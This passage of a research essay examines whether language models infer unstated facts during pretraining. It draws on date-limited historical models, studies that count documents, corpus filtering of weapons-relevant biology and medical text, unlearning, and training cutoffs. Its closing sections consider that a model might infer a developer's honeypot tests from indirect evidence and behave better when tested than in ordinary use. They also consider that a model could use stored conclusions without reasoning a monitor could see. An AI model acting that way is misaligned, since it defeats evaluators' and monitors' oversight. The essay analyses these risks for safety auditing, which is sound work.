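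### Asking a model from 1899 for modern physics

In *Machina Mirabilis* (2026), Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 and prompted it with observations that had led physicists to quantum mechanics and relativity. One prompt described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Another described Einstein's thought experiment in which a passenger in a lift can't tell whether gravity or acceleration is pressing them to the floor.

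Before post-training, the model favoured classical concepts, but some of its answers were striking. 张 reports that it responded to the photoelectric effect by suggesting that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which sounds close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets of energy. In most cases it failed, and it tended to imitate the phrasing of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena. Hla interprets the results cautiously.

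Even the best answer calls for caution. In the late 1890s George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a vast number of independent pulses in the ether. A pre-1900 corpus could easily contain his account, so the model may have taken a stated idea about X-rays and applied it to light. That would be a reasonable step for a physicist of the time, but it would not show that the model had pieced together an unstated fact.

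The prompts also gave the model a good deal of information. Einstein thought of the link between gravity and acceleration in 1907, so a prompt that describes his thought experiment about a lift gives the model much of that insight. Philipp Lenard didn't report until 1902 that brighter light doesn't increase the energy of the electrons it ejects, so a prompt that includes this observation provides evidence missing from the pre-1900 corpus.

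Hla also used modern language models later in the process, to produce training material and grade answers. Luo and colleagues note that the model learned to follow instructions from responses that a modern model had written freely. A grader trained on modern physics can also pass on information through its grades, even if its output never mentions quanta. Each pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, but over thousands of answers, a grader that more often passes those resembling the modern theory could steer the model towards it.

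### General relativity as a test

The most ambitious version comes from Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind. According to 张, he proposed at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that a model be trained on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis meant this as a test of general intelligence, and it is a poor test for the narrower question of what models infer in pretraining.

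Newton's laws explained almost every astronomical observation recorded by 1911. The best-known exception was the orbit of Mercury, which turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. A learner that discovered general relativity would therefore save almost no bits outside a handful of passages about Mercury, so by the code-length calculation the theory would hardly be worth storing.

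In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) makes a related argument about scientific invention. He distinguishes deduction (applying a known rule to a case), induction (deriving a rule from many cases) and abduction (proposing a new hypothesis to explain observations). He argues that Einstein had too few relevant observations to reach his axioms by induction. He concludes that language models could carry out the later deductions but are "structurally incapable" of the jump to the axioms. His historical point about scarce data is stronger than his conclusion about what language models can never do. But if he is right about the history, a model that failed Hassabis's test could still be very good at inferring hidden variables from plentiful evidence, because the test provides very little evidence.

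An experiment on orbits is closer to the question, because the evidence for the law was abundant. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues trained a model on orbital data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. According to 张, the model learned something from the data but did not find the common law, and instead produced a different law of gravity for each system, each with its own errors. In terms of the earlier formulas, it in effect used a separate $z$ for every document when all the documents shared one. The result may not carry over to language models, since this model was not trained on text, but as with the two copies of English, training missed a simplifying structure that the data shared.

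### Pretraining, the prompt and later training

A date-limited model's impressive answer can come from what it inferred in pretraining, from evidence in its prompt, or from what it learned in later training. Most tests so far mix at least two of these sources.

To isolate the contribution of pretraining, researchers would have to question the model without giving it any of the evidence. The thermoelectrics ranking comes closest because it uses no prompt and no later training. The Python test is furthest from this, since pre-1931 text contains no Python and the model has to learn the language from the examples it is given. Hla's prompts fall in between. The model needs the physics in its corpus to make sense of the photoelectric effect, but Hla selected that effect from all of nineteenth-century science and presented it in the prompt as something that needs explaining.

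The effect of later training is harder to judge, because it can add knowledge as well as reveal what a model already knows. By the strict standard, the base version of talkie recalled 2.9% of the events before its cutoff, and the conversational version recalled 34.5%. Much of this gain probably came from learning to answer questions in the expected form, so a base model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. But if the later training used modern models, as Luo and colleagues say it did for earlier historical models, a success after that training may reflect modern ideas.

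TypewriterLM offers a partial solution. Luo and colleagues taught it to follow instructions using responses built from pre-1913 passages. They discarded any response containing a word that was neither in its source passage nor on a short list of function words. Modern models still helped write and filter some of the material, so it wasn't completely separate from modern text. After this training, strict recall of events before the cutoff rose from 0.9% to 6.2%, and the team saw very little leakage about later events. Nobody seems to have asked a model trained this way about discoveries that its corpus only implied. Comparing the probabilities of true and false statements, as suggested above, would make instruction tuning unnecessary.

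The mathematical discoveries of current AI systems don't show whether models infer unstated facts during pretraining. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) recounts that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Such results come from extended reasoning, in which a system writes out many steps, tries alternatives and checks them before it answers. They show that a system can reach conclusions its corpus never stated, but it may have combined the separate pieces in those written steps, which is answer-time inference. 张 reports that Mullainathan called an AI disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős a real conceptual advance, while noting that it still combined ideas from the existing literature.

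### How much a failure reveals

The date-limited models are small and were trained on little text. The table compares three of them on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing scores about 25%, and on the events test, graded by the relaxed standard. The science scores are for the base models, and the event scores are for versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens in corpus | Science, easy / hard | Events before / after cutoff |
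|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model (to 1899) | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 37% / 24% | 13.5% / 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM (to 1913) | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43% / 28% | 20.3% / 0.6% |
| Talkie (to 1930) | 13 billion | 260 billion | 56% / 36% | 53.3% / 0.9% |

Before later training, Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions. If a model can't answer school science questions, we can't conclude anything from its failure to invent quantum theory about whether pretraining in general supports inference. Even talkie's corpus is less than a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's, because far more text has been written in modern times and researchers can't create more from 1910. Luo and colleagues trained on their corpus about 2.6 times over to compensate, but repeating the same text adds no new evidence.

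Old text also has to be transcribed from scanned pages, and the software that does this makes many mistakes. An error in a formula or place name can break the link between two documents that mention the same thing, so poor transcription may hurt a model's ability to combine scattered clues more than its general fluency. Nobody appears to have measured this. Modern models that read images can transcribe better, but they can also insert present-day facts into the old text, and Yakura and colleagues explain that talkie's developers avoided them for this reason. Levine and colleagues are building their own transcription system for historical documents.

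They also trained a second model on modern web text, using talkie's design and the same amount of computation. Talkie did worse than this model on standard tests, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did similarly well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The team suspects that poor transcription and the different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining gap. The tests' modern style may also explain part of it. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%.

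The twin would be a useful control in a test of hidden facts because its corpus explicitly states many discoveries from after 1930. If both models fail on a discovery, the question is too hard for a model of that size, and talkie's failure is not evidence about inference. If only the twin succeeds, talkie probably lacked the statement and did not infer the discovery from indirect evidence, although poor transcription could also explain its failure.

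Models with more recent cutoffs avoid most of the transcription problem. Luo and colleagues mention families of models built for financial research, which have up to 4 billion parameters and include a separate model for each year between 2000 and 2024. Researchers could repeat the thermoelectric design on such a family by choosing facts that scientists established in a known year and comparing the probabilities each model assigns to true and false statements about them. If the true statement gains an advantage only after the year of publication, the models probably learned it from text that states it. If the advantage grows gradually over the preceding years, either the implicit evidence was accumulating or someone had already proposed the idea in print. Searching the earlier text could help decide which.

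## Predicting what a model knows from what its corpus says

People also search a model's training text to estimate what the model knows before testing it. These estimates usually assume that the model knows only what its corpus states often enough, but it may also know some of what the corpus implies.

To see the difference, take the village again and ask a model which of ten provinces it is in.

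| What the corpus contains | Prediction if only statements count | Prediction if implications count too |
|---|---|---|
| 60 pages with clues, none naming the province | A guess from the village's name | Better than that guess |
| 120 such pages | The same guess | Better still |
| 60 pages with clues and 200 that name the province | Probably correct | Probably correct |
| The same corpus after someone deletes the 200 | Back to the guess | Still better than the guess |

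The two assumptions agree in the third row, which covers most well-known facts. Tests on well-known facts therefore can't show which assumption is right.

### Counting documents

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence that document counts predict what a model knows. For thousands of trivia questions, the researchers counted the documents in several large corpora that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. They found these mentions with software that matches names to database entries. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. People who had the background text in front of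 them did best on the questions with the fewest such documents, so those questions were not simply harder.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. For the second run, they deleted all the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus. It changed little on the rest, which the first model had mostly got wrong.

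This is good evidence that frequency matters, but weaker evidence about inference. The two assumptions disagree on questions with no relevant documents, and the researchers discarded all of these because a count of zero probably meant that the software had misread a name. A document that mentions both names also need not state the answer. When the researchers read a sample of 300 such documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The counts therefore mix statements of the answer with implicit evidence for it. In Mehri and Schütze's example, a page about Mary's French schools would count towards "French" as her native language, although no page states what her native language is.

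One of their checks does bear on inference. For questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning the subject of the question no longer predicted accuracy. If models often pieced answers together from pages about a subject, more pages should have helped. But this is limited evidence against inference, because most pages about a person are irrelevant to any one trivia question and the models tested were from 2022.

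A later method predicts knowledge more accurately than plain counts. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) starts from the share of paragraphs that contain the subject $s$, the answer $o$, or both:

$$I(s,o) = P(s,o)\,\log\frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)\,P(o)}.$$

The fraction compares how often the two names appear together with how often they would by chance. In the paper's example, a model may recall Nvidia's headquarters more easily than Apple's because "Apple" appears in many other contexts. The method takes the logarithm of $I$, rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, and raises it to the power $1 + 1/\Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the model's size in billions of parameters. A fact that scores 0.5 before this last step ends up at 0.25 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.47 for one with 10 billion.

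Across four models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters and 12,468 facts, plain co-occurrence gave an $R^2$ of 0.68 to 0.75, and the fuller measure gave 0.84 to 0.86. Predictions for single facts are probably worse than this suggests. For scores between 0 and 1, an $R^2$ of 0.84 implies a mean squared error of at most 0.04, but the paper reports errors of 0.046 to 0.056, so the $R^2$ probably describes averages over groups of facts. The formula also cannot make a prediction for the village, because when no paragraph names both the village and its province, $I$ is zero and its logarithm is undefined.

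### Rare facts learned and frequent facts forgotten

Searching a corpus for "Buffalo Bills" undercounts mentions of the team because it misses sentences that call it "Buffalo" or "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by labelling the mentions of people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, including pronouns and descriptions. The labelled corpus has 3.6 billion tokens and about 400 million labelled mentions. They trained 12 models on it, with 170 million to 1 billion parameters, and saved thousands of checkpoints during training.

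The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the subject's popularity or the number of passages mentioning either one. The models correctly answered about 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all the questions, most of which were about obscure subjects. At the sizes tested, larger models did better on facts with at least 100 passages mentioning both, but hardly any better on rarer facts.

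But frequency left much unexplained. Gottesman and colleagues tested the largest model every 20,000 updates and compared the facts it had learned and forgotten with the text it had just been trained on. It learned 8% of the facts that had appeared in 1 to 10 passages since the previous test, and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared in more than 1,000. The timing also depended on the type of fact. The model learned most about countries in the last fifth of training, and most about religions somewhat earlier.

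Explicit naming may be part of the reason. Among the most frequent facts, the ones the model got right had more passages that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. But this can't explain why the model learned some rare facts and not others, because the passages for both always used explicit names.

Inference could explain some of the rare successes. A model that has learned where someone was born, studied and worked may need only one mention of their nationality to learn it. But a lucky guess from the person's name could produce the same result, and so could seeing the fact late in training. Each of these rare facts had at least one passage containing both names, so the experiment doesn't cover facts that the corpus never states.

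### Questions the corpus doesn't answer

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) make the most direct comparison of stated and unstated answers in *NanoKnow*. They used nanochat, a family of small models trained on an open corpus of 97 million educational web pages. For each question in two standard sets, they retrieved the 100 best-matching pages, searched them for the exact answer, and had a language model check whether the surrounding text answered the question. About 66% of the questions in one set and 71% in the other passed.

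A model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 19.6% and 11.4% of these questions. It correctly answered 0.8% and 1.5% of the questions that failed the search, or about 10 of 1,220 and 46 of 3,080.

This is weaker support for the first assumption than it looks, because no amount of reasoning would settle many of the unanswered questions. One asks who sang "I ran all the way home", and an educational corpus is unlikely to contain clues that point to the Impalas. Gu and colleagues also took the low scores as confirmation that their search had worked. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it assumes that a model can't learn a fact its corpus doesn't state.

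A fairer test would measure the implicit evidence as well. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly, $n$ the number of documents that state the answer, and $E$ the number of bits by which all the other documents together favour it. Researchers could fit

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log(1+n) + c\,E$$

to a few thousand questions. If only statements count, $c$ should be zero. None of the studies above measured $E$. A strong language model could estimate it by reading each page about a subject and rating how well the page fits each possible answer, with the names replaced so that it can't rely on what it already knows. For 3,000 subjects with 60 pages each, that means reading 180,000 pages, which is far cheaper than training a model.

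### Removing a whole subject

Developers sometimes delete a subject from a corpus so that the model won't learn it. Doing so tests both assumptions in practice, though that is usually not their purpose.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep models from learning biology relevant to weapons. They compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms and deleted every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.4% of the 410 million documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, they used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage and kept about half of them. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

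The test on the removed subject had four options per question. The researchers gave it in two forms. One showed the model the options, and the other hid them and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer separately. The last column shows scores on a broad test of school and professional subjects. Guessing would score 25% on all of these tests.

| Filter | Removed subject, options shown | Removed subject, options hidden | General knowledge |
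|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list, plus classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data while trying to keep the rest of biology. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried deleting whole documents and also filtering individual tokens, which could remove a sentence about a disease from a news report and leave the rest. In one version of token filtering, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was never trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them.

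The largest filtered models scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering tokens slightly lowered their scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. When the models wrote free answers to common health questions, those trained on token-filtered text were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford also found that an unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the computation used by the largest model trained with placeholders to predict medical text equally badly. For whole-document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth.

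### What the filtered models' scores mean

Near-chance scores suggest that the models did not work out the missing subject from the remaining text, but these filters remove implicit evidence as well as explicit statements. O'Brien and colleagues' word list filters out documents for using the subject's vocabulary, whatever they say about it. For the village, this would mean deleting every page that mentions it, including the timetable and the price list. Similarly, Nadkarni and colleagues' retrained models stopped learning single facts altogether only after every document that mentioned either name was removed from the training data.

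The models were also small by current standards, and larger ones might infer more. Rathi and Radford's results show no sign of this within the sizes they tried. If larger models had inferred more of the missing medical knowledge, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models should have narrowed with size, but it widened. However, larger unfiltered models also learned medicine better from direct statements, which could hide a smaller gain from inference. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend might reverse in much more capable models, which could learn a great deal from the few passages that a filter misses.

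The scores that stayed above chance aren't evidence of inference either. With the options shown, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing, and the filtered models kept about half of that margin. With the options hidden, the filtered models' margin almost disappeared, so much of it probably came from the options. The original test was easy to exploit, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers had three other models answer from the options alone. For the version with options shown, they dropped the 405 questions that all three got right but kept those that only one or two got right.

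Knowing the subject must also help a model guess a plausible option, since the unfiltered model scored 73% on the 405 dropped questions and the more strictly filtered one scored 49%. A model could also recognise an inferred answer among four options without being able to rank it first when the options are hidden. The scores don't show how much of the remaining margin comes from each of these.

The word list also missed some relevant text. It caught about 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, and it probably catches a smaller share of text unlike the labelled examples. Even at 98%, a corpus with a million relevant documents would keep 20,000 of them. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier recognises medical content, but some of the text that improves a model's medical ability may contain none. They also note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered French phrases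 in English documents. A model can therefore learn something from a little leaked text without inferring anything.

A filter that deleted only the sentences stating an answer would be much more informative. Sindlinger and colleagues came close to this with individual facts, but they couldn't tell whether a model had inferred a fact, guessed it, or seen it in a sentence they had failed to remove.

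### Whether a corpus search can serve as an audit

Suppose a safety institute wants to know whether a model has a certain piece of dangerous knowledge, and the developer lets the institute search the training corpus. If models learn only facts that the corpus states, a thorough search that finds nothing is good evidence that the model doesn't know. If they also learn facts that the corpus only implies, the same search shows only that the model never read the fact, and it could still have inferred it.

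For small models and ordinary trivia, assuming that a model knows everything its corpus states is a larger error than assuming that it knows nothing else. In the first of Gu and colleagues' question sets, the corpus contained the answers to about 2,390 questions, but the 1.9-billion-parameter model got four fifths of them wrong. Assuming that it knew nothing beyond what the corpus stated would have been correct about 99% of the time. The first error should shrink as models become better at storing what they read, but the second could grow, particularly for technical subjects, where one fact often follows from several others.

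Search has practical limits as well. Gottesman and colleagues' labelled index found more correct passages than ordinary string searches for 66% to 80% of the entities tested. Adding nicknames and other aliases to a string search made the results worse. In one such search, the share of correct passages fell to 27%, because names like "Buffalo" also refer to other things. Even a perfect index would find only pages that mention the village. An auditor would have to know where the storm struck to recognise the storm report as evidence of the village's position, and would have to think of every possible line of reasoning to find every clue. A search is therefore most useful for choosing which questions to ask the model, including questions about facts that the corpus seems to imply but not to state.

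### Whether deleting statements deletes facts

The same problem arises when someone asks a developer to remove information. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes observed information, which appears explicitly in the training data, from latent information, which people can derive or elicit from the trained model because of patterns it learned. Latent information ranges from simple deductions to complex abilities, and it may be false.

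If Mary asked a developer to remove her native language from the training data, the developer would find no sentence that states it. The developer could remove the pages about her schools, books and employers, but the model would then lose most of what it knows about her. Dangerous facts first led Treutlein and colleagues to study this kind of inference. To remove such a fact, a careful developer would have to remove the surrounding subject too. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that this can work at their scale without much harm to general knowledge, though it also removes a good deal of harmless biology.

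Mehri and Schütze found that models can recall some facts without being able to draw inferences from them, so some of the remaining clues may be harmless. But nobody can yet tell from the corpus alone which facts a model will be able to reason from, so a developer has to test the model after filtering.

### How far a cutoff date limits knowledge

Researchers often rely on a model's training cutoff date to rule out exposure to a test. O'Brien and colleagues did so when they looked for guessable questions. Llama 3.3, one of the three models they used to guess answers, has a stated cutoff of December 2023, and the test appeared in March 2024. The model chose the right option 55% of the time without seeing the questions, and given those dates, it was unlikely to be repeating answers it had memorised from the test.

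If the stated date is accurate, the argument holds for the wording of the questions, but it doesn't cover the facts behind them, many of which were in scientific papers long before 2023. A cutoff is a reasonable bound on which documents a model was trained on, but a weaker one on facts that were already true and not yet established, because earlier text may imply them.

Whether models can infer unstated facts matters for tests that rely on new discoveries. If a model correctly answers a question about a chemical property first measured after its cutoff, testers usually suspect that the answer leaked into the corpus. If models can infer such properties from older papers, some of these answers will be real inferences, and a tester who discards them all will underestimate the model.

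### What a model could learn about its own training and tests

Rathi and Radford suggest that developers might also filter text about alignment and evaluation, such as descriptions of honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave while it appears to be unobserved. They expect their results to extend to such text but didn't test this.

Removing the documents that describe a developer's tests would be enough to keep a model from learning about them only if the model can't infer unstated facts from other documents. The developer's job advertisements, its published code, and contractors' complaints about a tedious grading task might together suggest how it tests its models, even if no document explains the method. A model that had inferred the method could behave better in tests than in ordinary use, and a search of its corpus for descriptions of the tests would find none.

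The pretraining corpus predates the model, so it can contain evidence about a developer's habits and about earlier models, but not about the results of tests that the developer has yet to run on this one. A testing method that has stayed the same for years is a hidden variable in the sense used here, unlike a newly designed test. Changing the tests between models would therefore limit what a model could infer about them, even if models are good at inference. In later stages of training, the model is graded directly and could learn about the graders without any scattered evidence.

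### Models that can reason or search before they answer

Many systems now look things up and write out long reasoning, so their answers depend only partly on what is in their weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions about the removed subject, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and the filtered models did well when the prompt contained that summary. Kandpal and colleagues found earlier that models did much better on rare facts when given a paragraph containing the answer. A system with a search engine can find such a paragraph itself, and one that reasons in writing can combine facts that it couldn't combine in a single forward pass, as GPT-4o did with two-hop questions.

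A developer who wants to keep such a system from producing a fact therefore has to consider what it can derive as well as what it stores. Whether the model already inferred the fact during training still matters for monitoring. Rathi and Radford argue that a capable model without the filtered knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which gives a monitor much more to detect. A model that had already stored the conclusion could use it without writing out that reasoning.
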